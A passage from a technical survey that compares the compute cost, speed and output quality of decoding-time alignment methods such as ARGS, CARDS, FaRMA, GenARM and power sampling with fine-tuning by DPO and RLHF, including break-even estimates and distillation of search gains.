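This is fewer than three candidates if Δ equals σ, and 16 if Δ is 2.33 times σ. The formula is a rough guide to how much a better scorer helps, but it does not show when search becomes worse than no search. In their model, the correct candidate always has a greater than one-in-n chance of scoring highest, so choosing the top-scoring candidate is still better than picking at random from the same pool.

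The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 reasoning questions. When each model scored steps by the probability it assigned to its own text, raising k from 1 to 4 left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. Llama's drop is only about one and a half times its standard error. With a reward model trained to judge individual steps, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Search over unfinished text can therefore help substantially when the scorer is trained to judge such text.

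Wider search can also fail for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which beam search uses the exact value function W and still discards every path to the best response. This happens because a prefix with many fairly good endings can have a higher W than one with a single excellent ending. The beam width needed to avoid this grows exponentially with response length, and for 40 tokens even 524,288 parallel prefixes are not enough.

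Berdoz and colleagues found that adding beams to a search over Alignment-Aware Decoding's token scores did not always improve the output, which reminded them of reward hacking. Adding an entropy threshold made wider beams useful in some cases. Diagnosing a decline at greater width as reward hacking therefore also requires showing that the reward model's score for the finished response kept rising while an independent measure of quality fell.

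## What computation is spent in place of training

Fine-tuning takes a large amount of computation once, before anyone uses the model. Decoding-time methods add computation to every token the model generates, so the total computation they add depends on how much text people request.

Running a language model on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or about 1.4 × 10^10 operations for a model with 7 billion parameters. The counts below are in passes, where one pass is this amount of computation. They are for a scorer as large as the base model and leave out the computation for attention, which matters mainly for long texts.

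They also assume caching. A model that reads text in one direction can store its internal results for earlier tokens, because later tokens do not change them. Deng and Raffel chose a one-directional reward model for this reason. If it scores 20 candidates at each of 128 positions, it processes 2,560 tokens with caching, compared with 165,120 if it rereads the whole prefix for every candidate.

### The work behind each token

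The table shows the number of passes for each token the user receives. The last two columns show the number of consecutive steps the base model takes when all candidates run in parallel.

| Design | Base-model passes | Scorer passes | Steps before first word | Steps for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1 | 0 | 1 | 128 |
| Value function that scores all next tokens at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 128 |
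| ARGS, 10 candidates | 1 | 10 | 1 | 128 |
| DeAL, 10 candidates, 32 tokens of lookahead | 320 | 330 | 33 | 4,097 |
| Blockwise decoding, 6 blocks of 32 tokens | 6 | 6 | 32 | 128 |
| Best-of-20 | 20 | 20 | 128 | 128 |

A value function that processes each candidate separately takes as much computation as ARGS. DeAL needs no scorer passes when a program checks the rule, and its experiments used very small reward models, but it still has to generate the 320 lookahead tokens. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this slows decoding and suggest generating the lookahead with a model that needs less computation. A 1-billion-parameter model would reduce the lookahead computation to a seventh, but the lookahead would then show how the smaller model finishes the text.

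The methods can rank differently by total computation than by delay. Best-of-N has the longest wait for the first word, but with enough processors it finishes the whole response in about the time plain sampling takes, plus the time for scoring. DeAL can show the first word much earlier but finish far later, because each token has to wait for a new lookahead.

Memory is a separate constraint. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model occupies 14 gigabytes, and a reward model of the same size doubles that. Generating candidate responses in parallel also takes memory to cache each one's attention keys and values. The original LLaMA 7B caches about half a megabyte per token, so 64 responses of 1,000 tokens need about 34 gigabytes, more than the two models together.

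Measured decoding times vary with the size of the reward model. Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS with ten candidates took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding on OPT-2.7B. Their reward models for OPT had 125 and 350 million parameters, and ten passes through these multiply the number of operations by about 1.5 and 2.3, respectively. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model as large as the base model. ARGS then took 32 minutes to generate 100 summaries, about sixteen times the 2 minutes needed without steering, although it multiplies the number of operations by only eleven.

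### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

A rough estimate shows how much text a model must write before the extra work of ARGS exceeds the cost of fine-tuning. It rests on these assumptions:

- The developer would otherwise tune a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, going once through 112,000 pairs of responses. This is the size of the HH-RLHF training set that Khanov and colleagues used.
- Each response has 200 tokens, and prompts cost nothing. The data then contain 44.8 million tokens.
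- Training takes eight operations per parameter per token: two to run the model, four to compute the changes to its weights, and two to run DPO's frozen reference model.
- ARGS uses ten candidates and a 7-billion-parameter reward model that someone else has already trained.
- An operation costs the same in training as in generation, and both methods produce equally good responses.

Tuning then takes 44.8 million × 7 billion × 8, or about 2.5 × 10^18 operations. Ten reward passes add 1.4 × 10^11 operations per generated token, so they match the computation used for tuning after about 18 million tokens, or 140,000 responses of 128 tokens. A service that answers 10,000 requests a day would generate that many responses in two weeks.

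A smaller reward model moves this point in proportion to its size:

| Scoring for each token | Added operations | Break-even tokens | Break-even responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 passes, 7 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10^11 | 18 million | 140,000 |
| 10 passes, 3 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^10 | 42 million | 330,000 |
| 10 passes, 350 million parameters | 7.0 × 10^9 | 360 million | 2.8 million |
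| 10 passes, 125 million parameters | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1 billion | 7.8 million |
| 1 pass, 7 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10^10 | 180 million | 1.4 million |

Smaller reward models may also guide less well. When Li and colleagues used ARGS to steer LLaMA 7B with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, GPT-4 rated the responses 3.49 out of 10 on average. The unsteered model had scored higher in their main test.

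The estimate depends heavily on leaving out the computation used to train the reward model. Training it on the same pairs takes six operations per parameter per token, since no reference model has to be run. That is three quarters of the computation DPO takes, so the saving shrinks to a quarter and the break-even point falls to 35,000 responses.

The case for steering is much stronger when a small model guides a large one. With the same data and assumptions, tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes 2.5 × 10^19 operations. Training a 7-billion-parameter guide like the one Xu and colleagues used for GenARM takes 1.9 × 10^18. The guide then adds one pass per token, which takes a tenth of the computation of the base model's pass. Fine-tuning uses less total computation only after about 13 million responses.

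The least realistic assumption is probably that every operation takes the same amount of processing time. When a processor generates text for one user, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. Scoring ten candidates together can then take little longer than scoring one. A busy service fills the idle capacity with other users' requests, so extra passes displace some of those requests. The operation count is then closer to the processing time the extra passes actually use.

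### Scoring every next token in one pass

FaRMA (Rashid et al., 2025) reduces ARGS's ten reward-model passes to one. Its reward model has the architecture of a language model and scores every token in the vocabulary in a single pass over the prefix, so considering more candidates requires no additional passes.

Training alternates between two losses. One is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses. The other fits the score of each prefix to the best score available one token later:

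½ ( V_θ(prefix) − max_v V_θ(prefix, v) )²

This resembles the target of CD-Q, but uses the maximum instead of the average over the base model's next tokens. An ordinary reward model would need tens of thousands of passes to find the maximum over a whole vocabulary, but here it takes one pass.

The two targets can rank tokens differently. In an example from the paper, one token leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding scores them 0 and 4, while FaRMA scores them 6 and 4. Rashid and colleagues argue that a score meant to improve the base model should not depend on what that model tends to write. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a prefix that can lead to the best response scores at least as high as any other.

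A partial response can be scored by its best possible continuation, but that continuation is useful only if the decoder can find it. Even a poor opening gets a high score, because some continuation could retract it and then answer perfectly, even if the base model would almost never write that continuation. In practice, the maximum of many noisy score estimates also tends to be too high.

The results are still good. The table shows the average score from a separate reward model and the total time for 100 summaries and 50 dialogue responses. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct generated the summaries, and Pythia 2.8B generated the dialogue responses.

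| Method | Summaries: reward | Minutes | Dialogue: reward | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| FaRMA, half-size reward model | not tested | not tested | 1.41 | 3 |

FaRMA took about a sixth of ARGS's time and scored higher on both tasks. It scored slightly lower than CARDS in dialogue, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Han and colleagues had found that scoring the whole vocabulary at once was less accurate than evaluating each candidate separately, so FaRMA's different training loss may matter as much as its architecture. Even FaRMA took two and a half times as long as the unsteered model, while a model tuned with DPO took no extra time.

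### Rejecting segments instead of whole responses

ARGS spends most of its computation on the reward model, whereas best-of-N spends it on text that the user never sees. CARDS reduces both costs by writing a segment, scoring it once, and either keeping it or trying again. It accepts a segment that ends at token t with probability

min{ 1, exp( λ ( r(x, y_≤t) − τ_t ) ) }

The threshold τ_t rises steadily along the response toward a target score, because longer prefixes tend to score higher. In the main experiments, it started halfway between the reward model's score for the prompt and the target score. If the prompt scores 4.5, the target is 8.5, and the response can have 128 tokens, the threshold is 6.5 at the start and 7.0 after 32 tokens. With the paper's λ of about 1.43, a segment ending at token 32 with a score of 6.5 has a 49 per cent chance of acceptance.

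CARDS accepts or rejects each segment separately, so a rejection wastes one segment instead of a whole response. If a response has four segments and each independently passes a third of the time, CARDS generates an average of 12 segments, while a method that rejects whole responses needs 81 attempts, or 324 segments.

Li and colleagues counted the model calls per response and timed 100 responses to HH-RLHF prompts with LLaMA 7B. TreeBoN is the tree search by Qiu and colleagues.

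| Method | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| Rejecting whole responses | 2,554 | 20 | 224.3 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

CARDS took 68 per cent less time than best-of-20, and 80 per cent less with a Mistral model. But both main comparisons overstate its advantage. ARGS used 40 candidates per token, although Khanov and colleagues had found little benefit beyond ten. Best-of-20 took about as long per call as the method that draws one response after another, which suggests that its 20 samples did not run in parallel. On hardware that could run them in parallel, best-of-20 might finish before CARDS, though it would still do more computation.

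The saving also depends on the target score. In Rashid and colleagues' summarization test, raising the target from 2.08 to 8.5 increased CARDS's average reward from 1.73 to 2.60 but also increased its time from 17 to 78 minutes. In dialogue, a target of 8.5 took 110 minutes and produced a lower reward than a target of 4.25, which took 50 minutes.

Serving several users at once is harder, because their segments end at different points and some need rewriting. As a simple solution, Li and colleagues end all segments in a batch together, based on their average uncertainty. With four prompts per batch instead of one, the reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74 and base-model calls rose from 568 to 927. They suggest rescheduling the batch after every token, as existing systems for serving language models do, but they had not yet added this to CARDS.

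### Consulting the scorer less often

Sparse inference-time alignment, the method of Hu and colleagues, consults its value function only when the base model is uncertain. Let f be the fraction of tokens that it steers and k the number of candidates. With a scorer as large as the base model, each returned token takes

1 + (1 − f) + fk

passes. The middle term is easy to overlook. Before it can score the next candidate, the value function has to read the tokens it skipped, although it can read them together. With ten candidates, steering a fifth of the tokens takes 3.8 passes instead of 11. A scorer like FaRMA's needs two passes per token at any f, so skipping tokens would save little arithmetic.

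Hu and colleagues also tried choosing which tokens to steer at random, by position, and by attention patterns. Entropy was the most reliable signal, and the best threshold was usually near 1, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens. Harmful requests made the base model more uncertain and so required more steering, which means the computation this method needs varies with what users ask.

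In most tests, steering about 20 per cent of tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering 20 to 40 per cent matched a search over chunks of text while using a quarter to half of that search's computation. Combining sparse steering with best-of-N matched the quality of best-of-N alone with a sixth to a third of the base-model passes. The time savings on H200 processors were also substantial, but the value function took up extra memory.

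Evaluating a tiny guide less often saves almost no time. The guide that Zhu and colleagues used has 4 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of most of their base models. Their rule for skipping uncertain interventions removed over 70 per cent of the guide's evaluations, but total time hardly changed because the base model accounted for nearly all of it.

### Spending a fixed budget earlier

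AdaSearch, the blockwise method of Quamar and colleagues, does not reduce the budget but spends more of it on the opening. The number of candidates for block i is

α_i = α_1 γ^(i−1)

where γ is below 1. With a budget of 120 blocks and γ = 0.5, the method samples 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates at four successive points instead of 30 at each. The total number of tokens is the same, but the first block needs memory for 64 parallel candidates.

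The schedule starts with more candidates because reward scores differ most at the beginning. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the variance among candidates fell by nearly 46 per cent from the first block to the second and by more than 75 per cent by the fourth. Extra samples therefore help less in later blocks. Values of γ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, since a steeper decline left too few candidates for the later blocks.

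With the same budget as best-of-30, this schedule raised Llama 2 7B's win rate against its unsteered output from 79.67 to 85.00 per cent on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions. On school mathematics, Mistral 7B's win rate rose from 53.67 to 77.22 per cent, but Pythia 6.9B's fell from 21.67 to 19.11. A developer could use the gains to reach a given quality with fewer samples, but the number saved depends on the model and task.

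### Drafting and early rejection

Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the distribution of the output. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all of them in one parallel pass. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the algorithm accepts it with probability min{1, p/q}. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement in proportion to max{0, p − q}, which corrects exactly for the draft model's bias. If each token has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, a draft of four tokens yields an average of 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. The method does not reduce the total arithmetic, because the large model still processes the rejected tokens.

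In speculative decoding, a steered model has to check drafted tokens against the steered probabilities, so the scorer must evaluate every position in the draft. A language-model guide or a scorer like FaRMA's can do this in one parallel pass. ARGS would have to score ten candidates at each position, or 40 for a draft of four tokens, including candidates at positions after the first rejected token. Strong steering would also reduce the acceptance rate unless the draft model had similar preferences.

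Speculative rejection reduces total work by starting many responses and dropping the lowest-scoring ones before they are complete. If it starts 64 and halves the number after each quarter of the length, it generates as much text as 30 full responses. TreeBoN combines this pruning with new continuations of the partial responses that remain, and in Li and colleagues' test it took 59 per cent less time than best-of-20. The saving depends on scores for unfinished text, but Qiu and colleagues, who developed TreeBoN, found that an ordinary reward model's early scores were poor predictors of its final ones.

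### The training that remains

Only methods that use programmed checks work without a learned scorer. ARGS, CARDS, AdaSearch and best-of-N need a reward model, which a user may be able to download. FaRMA needs a specialized reward model with one output for each token in the base model's vocabulary, so a base model with a different vocabulary needs a new reward model.

Training a value function can take more compute than training the model it replaces. If the base model, reward model and value function are all the same size, each training token takes two operations per parameter to generate, two to score and six to learn from. That makes ten, compared with eight for DPO on the same number of tokens. Hu and colleagues avoid the generation step by training on existing responses, but a reward model still has to score them. Training a small guide for a large model takes much less compute, as in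 the GenARM estimate.

Rashid and colleagues say that reward models take less computation to train than language models, even when the two are the same size. Their own figures indicate the opposite when training time is multiplied by the number of processors, as in the table. Each row of the table uses a single type of processor.

| Task | ARGS reward model | FaRMA reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
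| Summaries | 6.0 hours | 4.7 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Dialogue | 8.6 hours | 7.3 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Varied instructions | 8.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 3.7 hours |

FaRMA took more processor time than DPO to train and more than twice as long to generate text. DPO probably had an advantage because it used LoRA, and spreading the reward models' training over four processors wastes some time. On these figures, steering one model toward one fixed objective uses more processor time than fine-tuning it, from the first response onward.

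The calculation changes when there are many objectives. If 1,000 users each already have a suitable reward model, tuning a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each user takes 2.5 × 10^21 operations in total. Under the earlier assumptions, steering with ten reward passes per token takes less computation than tuning until the average user has requested 140,000 responses.

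## Whether decoding can replace fine-tuning

The break-even estimates assumed that steering and fine-tuning produce equally good responses. Whether they do depends on the method, the size of the model and the judge.

Fine-tuning keeps serving simple, because the trained model needs only one pass per token and no scorer in memory. Training can also teach a model responses that it almost never writes. If a good response has a probability of one in a million, best-of-N needs about a million draws on average to find it, but a developer can add it directly to the training data. Fine-tuning can also retain the benefits of search if a developer runs a slow decoder once, trains the model on its output, and then serves the improved model at normal speed.

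The case for decoding is that it adapts more easily than fine-tuning when the objective or the base model changes. A decoder can use a different λ for every request, while a fine-tuned model keeps the balance that its developer chose (although DeRa can shift it by mixing in the reference model's logits). A developer who replaces the base model has to repeat PPO or DPO training but may be able to reuse a scorer. Khanov and colleagues add that decoding could let smaller institutions adapt models that they cannot afford to train. Huang and colleagues recommend DeAL over RLHF when the objective is unknown during development or differs between users.

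### How much depends on the judge

Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with PPO and DPO on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. All three methods started from the same fine-tuned OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

The reward model that scored the replies was also used to guide ARGS and train PPO, but not to train DPO, which put DPO at a disadvantage. Even by this reward model's scores, ARGS barely led PPO. For a gap of 0.10, the model predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring reply 52.5 per cent of the time.

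GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as highly as PPO in 72.33 per cent of comparisons. This is better evidence because GPT-4 had no part in the steering, though the figure counts ties as successes. The fine-tuned models may also have been weak baselines. The DPO model scored only 0.096 for diversity, which is calculated by multiplying the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are unique. A model would get that score if 46 per cent of its sequences of each length were unique, so the DPO model must have repeated itself a great deal.

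Xu and colleagues found the opposite with LLaMA 7B on HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare each method's replies to 300 prompts with those of a DPO-trained model, limiting each reply to 128 tokens.

| Method | Beat DPO | Tied | Lost to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |
| Transfer Q\* | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |

Only GenARM did as well as DPO, and its small lead is well within the margin of error for 300 prompts. Transfer Q\* and CARDS did worse even though they took 131 and 87 seconds per reply, compared with 7 for GenARM. In this test, Transfer Q\* generated only 20 tokens before scoring a candidate, so its reward model was still scoring mostly unfinished text.

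GenARM tied with DPO but needed just as much training. Its guide model and the DPO model were both LoRA fine-tunes of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and each was trained for one pass through the same comparisons. GenARM also had to run two models to generate each token, while DPO ran only one.

The DPO baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been. *LLMdoctor*, published in 2026, again compares its method with DPO on LLaMA 7B and HH-RLHF, using the same learning rate, KL penalty and number of epochs (one) as Xu and colleagues. If those settings are poor for DPO, both comparisons make steering look better relative to DPO than it is.

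### Guiding larger models

The evidence for GenARM is stronger when the guide is smaller than the base model. In the Tulu 2 tests, Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with DPO models published by Tulu 2's developers, so the baseline is less likely to have been poorly tuned. The guide beat DPO when it steered the 7-billion-parameter base model and almost matched it at 13 billion, but at 70 billion it recovered only the 70 per cent or so mentioned earlier. Because the guide did worse relative to DPO as the base model grew, a small guide looks like a partial substitute for training a large model, useful mainly when that training is unaffordable.

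Xu and colleagues also tested adjustable objectives on Alpaca 7B by combining two guides in GenARM and varying their weights. GPT-4 judged the replies to 500 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM did better than Rewarded Soups and about as well as multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a new model for each setting of the weights. This supports the claim that decoding can offer a choice of objectives without much loss of quality, at least with two objectives and a small model.

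### Equal drift is not equal computation

Mudgal and colleagues compared Controlled Decoding with PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with a different form of regularization. They trained each method several times on PaLM 2-XXS with different KL penalties to compare results at similar KL divergences from the base model. Blockwise CD-Q gave longer replies than any of the fine-tuned models at the same KL divergence. It also had much higher win rates than PPO and IPO when PaLM 2-L judged helpfulness and harmlessness, and it beat IPO on summaries.

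These comparisons hold the KL divergence constant, but not the computation. A blockwise decoder with K candidates generates about K times as much text as a DPO model that answers once. Mudgal and colleagues therefore let the DPO model use best-of-K as well, with K set to 4, 8 or 16. Blockwise CD-Q still produced longer replies at the same KL divergence, and its lead grew with K.

Reply length is an unusually easy reward to predict, however. For helpfulness and harmlessness, "Controlled Decoding from Language Models" reports the equal-computation test only at K = 4 and only on top of the DPO model, where blockwise CD-Q and best-of-K performed equally well. It does not compare CD-Q on the original base model with DPO plus best-of-K, which would have been the fairest test of whether decoding can replace training on that task.

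A comparison on newer models favours fine-tuning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) tests Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B on 1,024 prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset. It compares decoding methods with two fine-tuning methods, Safe-RLHF, which uses separate models of reward and harm, and SafeDPO, a version of DPO designed for safety. On Llama, Safe-RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness when responses were scored with separate reward and harm models. Best-of-N with a calibrated penalty for harm was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q were all less helpful than the unsteered model.

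GPT-4o-mini also put Safe-RLHF first and rated best-of-N about level with SafeDPO, but it rated CD-Q much higher than the other judges had. The judges probably measured different things. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73 across all methods, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models, so it seems to have judged general quality. CD-Q's results are also uncertain because the original code was unavailable and the researchers used language models to help write their own version.

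Choosing among finished responses (best-of-N) thus came closer to matching fine-tuning than token-level steering did. This is consistent with the doubts about scoring unfinished text, although best-of-N also had the advantage of generating several responses.

### Reasoning without further training

For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. Karan and Du argue in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) that better sampling from the base model can match this training, and sometimes beat it, without any reward model. Their target is the power distribution, which is proportional to

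π_ref(y | x)^α

with α above 1. This is the tilted policy for the reward log π_ref(y | x) at λ = α − 1. If the only two possible answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, setting α = 4 changes them to 0.84 and 0.16. The method helps when the answers that the model already finds more probable are also more often correct.

Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, so a slightly less probable token can be favored if it leads to a much more probable ending. Karan and Du sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that repeatedly propose changes and accept or reject them so that the results gradually approach a target distribution.

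*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduces their main findings and concludes that sampling can recover a substantial part of the gains from reinforcement learning. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compared the result with power sampling at α = 4. Every method had a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. MATH-500 contains competition-style problems, and AIME is a harder American contest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt.

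| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 71.1 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 71.8 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Power sampling | 73.5 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18 per cent of the gain from training. It recovered 19 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 27 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. On AIME, it was no better than greedy decoding. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, and repetition nearly doubled, so the sampler often failed on long solutions.

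The sampling algorithm may be partly responsible. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), existing samplers do not reproduce the power distribution accurately. Its method instead trains the model toward that distribution. A modest amount of this training increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in several attempts. Fine-tuning can therefore make correct answers easier to find in a later search.

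### What training adds to the base model

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many problems each model could solve with many attempts. On 120 AIME problems, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 19.8 per cent on a single attempt, and the base model solved 10.3 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 per cent and the trained model 61.4. Reinforcement learning had mainly made correct answers more frequent, without increasing the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts.

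This result favours decoding in principle, because the base model already gives some probability to the correct answers. But to use them, a decoder would need a reliable way to pick the correct answer out of 256 or a way to steer toward it.

To find out which choices mattered, Zhang and colleagues combined the two models during decoding. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, a rise equal to 90.5 per cent of the gain from training.

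Simple rules could not reproduce most of this. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing that word at fixed kinds of position lowered accuracy to 4.5 per cent. The base model's confidence was a good guide to where training had changed its predictions most, but the knowledge of which token to write there came from training.

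The combined decoder cannot replace fine-tuning, since it runs the fine-tuned model at every step, but it kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, about six percentage points more than the fine-tuned model, though each attempt required both models. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, in proportions that matched the combined decoder's accuracy on one attempt, solved only 61.5 per cent.

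### Steering a fine-tuned model

Developers can combine decoding-time alignment with fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues used the same 125-million-parameter reward model for RLHF and for DeAL on Dolly-v2-3B, then applied DeAL to the RLHF-trained model. The table gives the percentage of responses judged harmless or helpful.

| Method | HarmfulQ: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33% | 43% |
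| DeAL, harmlessness reward | 83% | 33% |
| DeAL, helpfulness reward | 10% | 70% |
| DeAL, joint reward | 83% | 53% |
| RLHF, joint reward | 80% | 70% |
| RLHF and DeAL | 93% | 70% |

With the joint reward, DeAL matched RLHF on harmful questions but was less helpful. Combining the two did at least as well as every other method on both tests. The percentages again match whole numbers of responses out of 30, so RLHF's lead over DeAL in helpfulness may be only five responses, and the combination's lead over RLHF in harmlessness only four. This ranking is much less certain than the large improvements over the original model.

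Fine-tuning can also reduce the amount of search needed. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise CD-Q to a DPO model, using a scorer that had not been trained on that model's output. The combination reached about the same win rate and total KL divergence as CD-Q alone with a quarter of the candidates (K = 8 instead of K = 32). Fine-tuning accounted for about 2.5 of the 5 nats of divergence, and decoding for the rest. The formula for blockwise decoding implies about two 32-token blocks per reply at both values of K, or at most 64 tokens, so the saving could be different for long answers.

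More recently, Berdoz and colleagues applied Alignment-Aware Decoding to the published DPO versions of OLMo 2, an openly developed model family. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the method's answers to the DPO model's greedy answers in 71.5 per cent of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 75.2 per cent at 13 billion. The method runs two models, so best-of-2 from the DPO model is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the method won 64.6 and 65.2 per cent of comparisons.

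Smaller experiments with Alignment-Aware Decoding suggest that ordinary decoding can leave much of what a model learned from DPO unused. In one, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on a tenth of the Skywork preference data. With ordinary decoding, the average score from a separate reward model rose only from 13.25 to 13.64, but Alignment-Aware Decoding raised it to 19.27. The score probably exaggerates the benefit. With the 3-billion-parameter model from the human study, the reward model scored the method's responses above those from greedy DPO decoding in 72 per cent of comparisons, while human raters preferred them in 58.7 per cent.

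*Scalable Power Sampling* reports that power sampling also improved DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks, but the gains were smaller than for models without such training. One would expect this if power sampling and reinforcement learning both mostly make likely answers even likelier.

### Training the gains into the weights

If search finds better responses, a developer can fine-tune the model to produce them directly. Berdoz and colleagues did this when they had only a tenth of the usual preference data:

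1. They trained a model with DPO on the available data.
2. For the same prompts, Alignment-Aware Decoding wrote the "preferred" responses, and ordinary sampling from the DPO model wrote the "rejected" ones.
3. They ran DPO on these pairs, starting again from the model before preference training.
4. They used the new model to write better preferred responses, and trained once more.

According to the reward model used as judge, the result came close to training on the full dataset. The extra rounds needed no new human comparisons, but they could not correct a preference that the original tenth of the data misrepresented.

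Distillation, which trains one model to imitate the output of a slower system, can preserve most of a large gain in accuracy. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a system that combines the answers of the best 50 models from a population of 5,000. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the system raised accuracy on GSM8K from 58.8 to 76.4 per cent. A single model trained on the system's reasoning reached 74.9 per cent, keeping over nine tenths of the gain. Training it took about 2 per cent as much compute as building the original system. The 50 models have different weights, so this is not decoding-time alignment, but distillation can also reduce the compute needed to serve a slow decoder.

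*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of best-of-N distillation makes the model only as good as best-of-N from the original. Repeating the process can improve the model further. A model that perfectly imitates best-of-4 can generate four responses and return the best, which is equivalent to choosing the best of 16 from the original model. Four rounds of training would be equivalent to best-of-256. The developer never has to compare more than four responses at a time, but the risk of reward hacking also grows to that of best-of-256.

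Another option is to keep the search and train the model to work well with it. Suppose one model solves an easy problem 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 10 per cent of the time, while another solves each 40 per cent of the time. The first is better on a single attempt, averaging 50 per cent against 40, so standard training would favour it. But in a search with four attempts at each problem and a perfect checker, the second averages 87 per cent and the first only 67.

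*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes two ways to account for best-of-N during training. Balashankar and colleagues adjust the reward, while Chow and colleagues use reinforcement learning to optimize the response that best-of-N selects. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) derive training losses for several common search strategies and report that models trained with these losses benefit substantially more from extra computation than models with standard training. These methods fine-tune a model for the decoding strategy it will use, so neither fine-tuning nor decoding replaces the other.

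### Who can use these methods

Best-of-N and written revision need only complete responses, so they work with almost any commercial interface. Blockwise decoding also needs the interface to continue a partial response. Token-level methods need next-token probabilities as well, preferably for the whole vocabulary.

In their 2024 preprint, Huang and colleagues wrote that no model provider gave outsiders complete access to next-token probabilities during decoding. This restriction weakens the argument that decoding-time alignment serves people who cannot train the model, because users of a closed model may lack the probabilities too. Users of an open-weight model can choose either approach. Interfaces change, so anyone planning to steer a closed model would need to check the current terms.

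The case for replacing fine-tuning with decoding-time alignment is strongest for people who can run a large open model but lack the resources to train it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes. Standard full fine-tuning also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight, which raises the total to at least 560 gigabytes at the same precision. LoRA avoids most of this extra memory but still requires running the large model over all the training data. A 7-billion-parameter guide model adds only 14 gigabytes of weights during generation, and someone else may already have trained it.

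Model developers have full access to their own models, so their choice depends more on how often the objective or the model changes. Frequent model updates favour decoding only if the scorer does not need retraining each time. Mudgal and colleagues provide evidence that a scorer can work with another model without retraining, but they tested this on benchmark prompts, not on requests to a working service.

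## Whether decoding-time methods can enforce safety limits

A developer may want a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a set level. A weighted sum of rewards, as in DeAL's experiments, does not ensure that harm stays below that level. The weights set how much extra helpfulness justifies a given increase in harm, but the resulting harm also depends on the base model and on what users ask.

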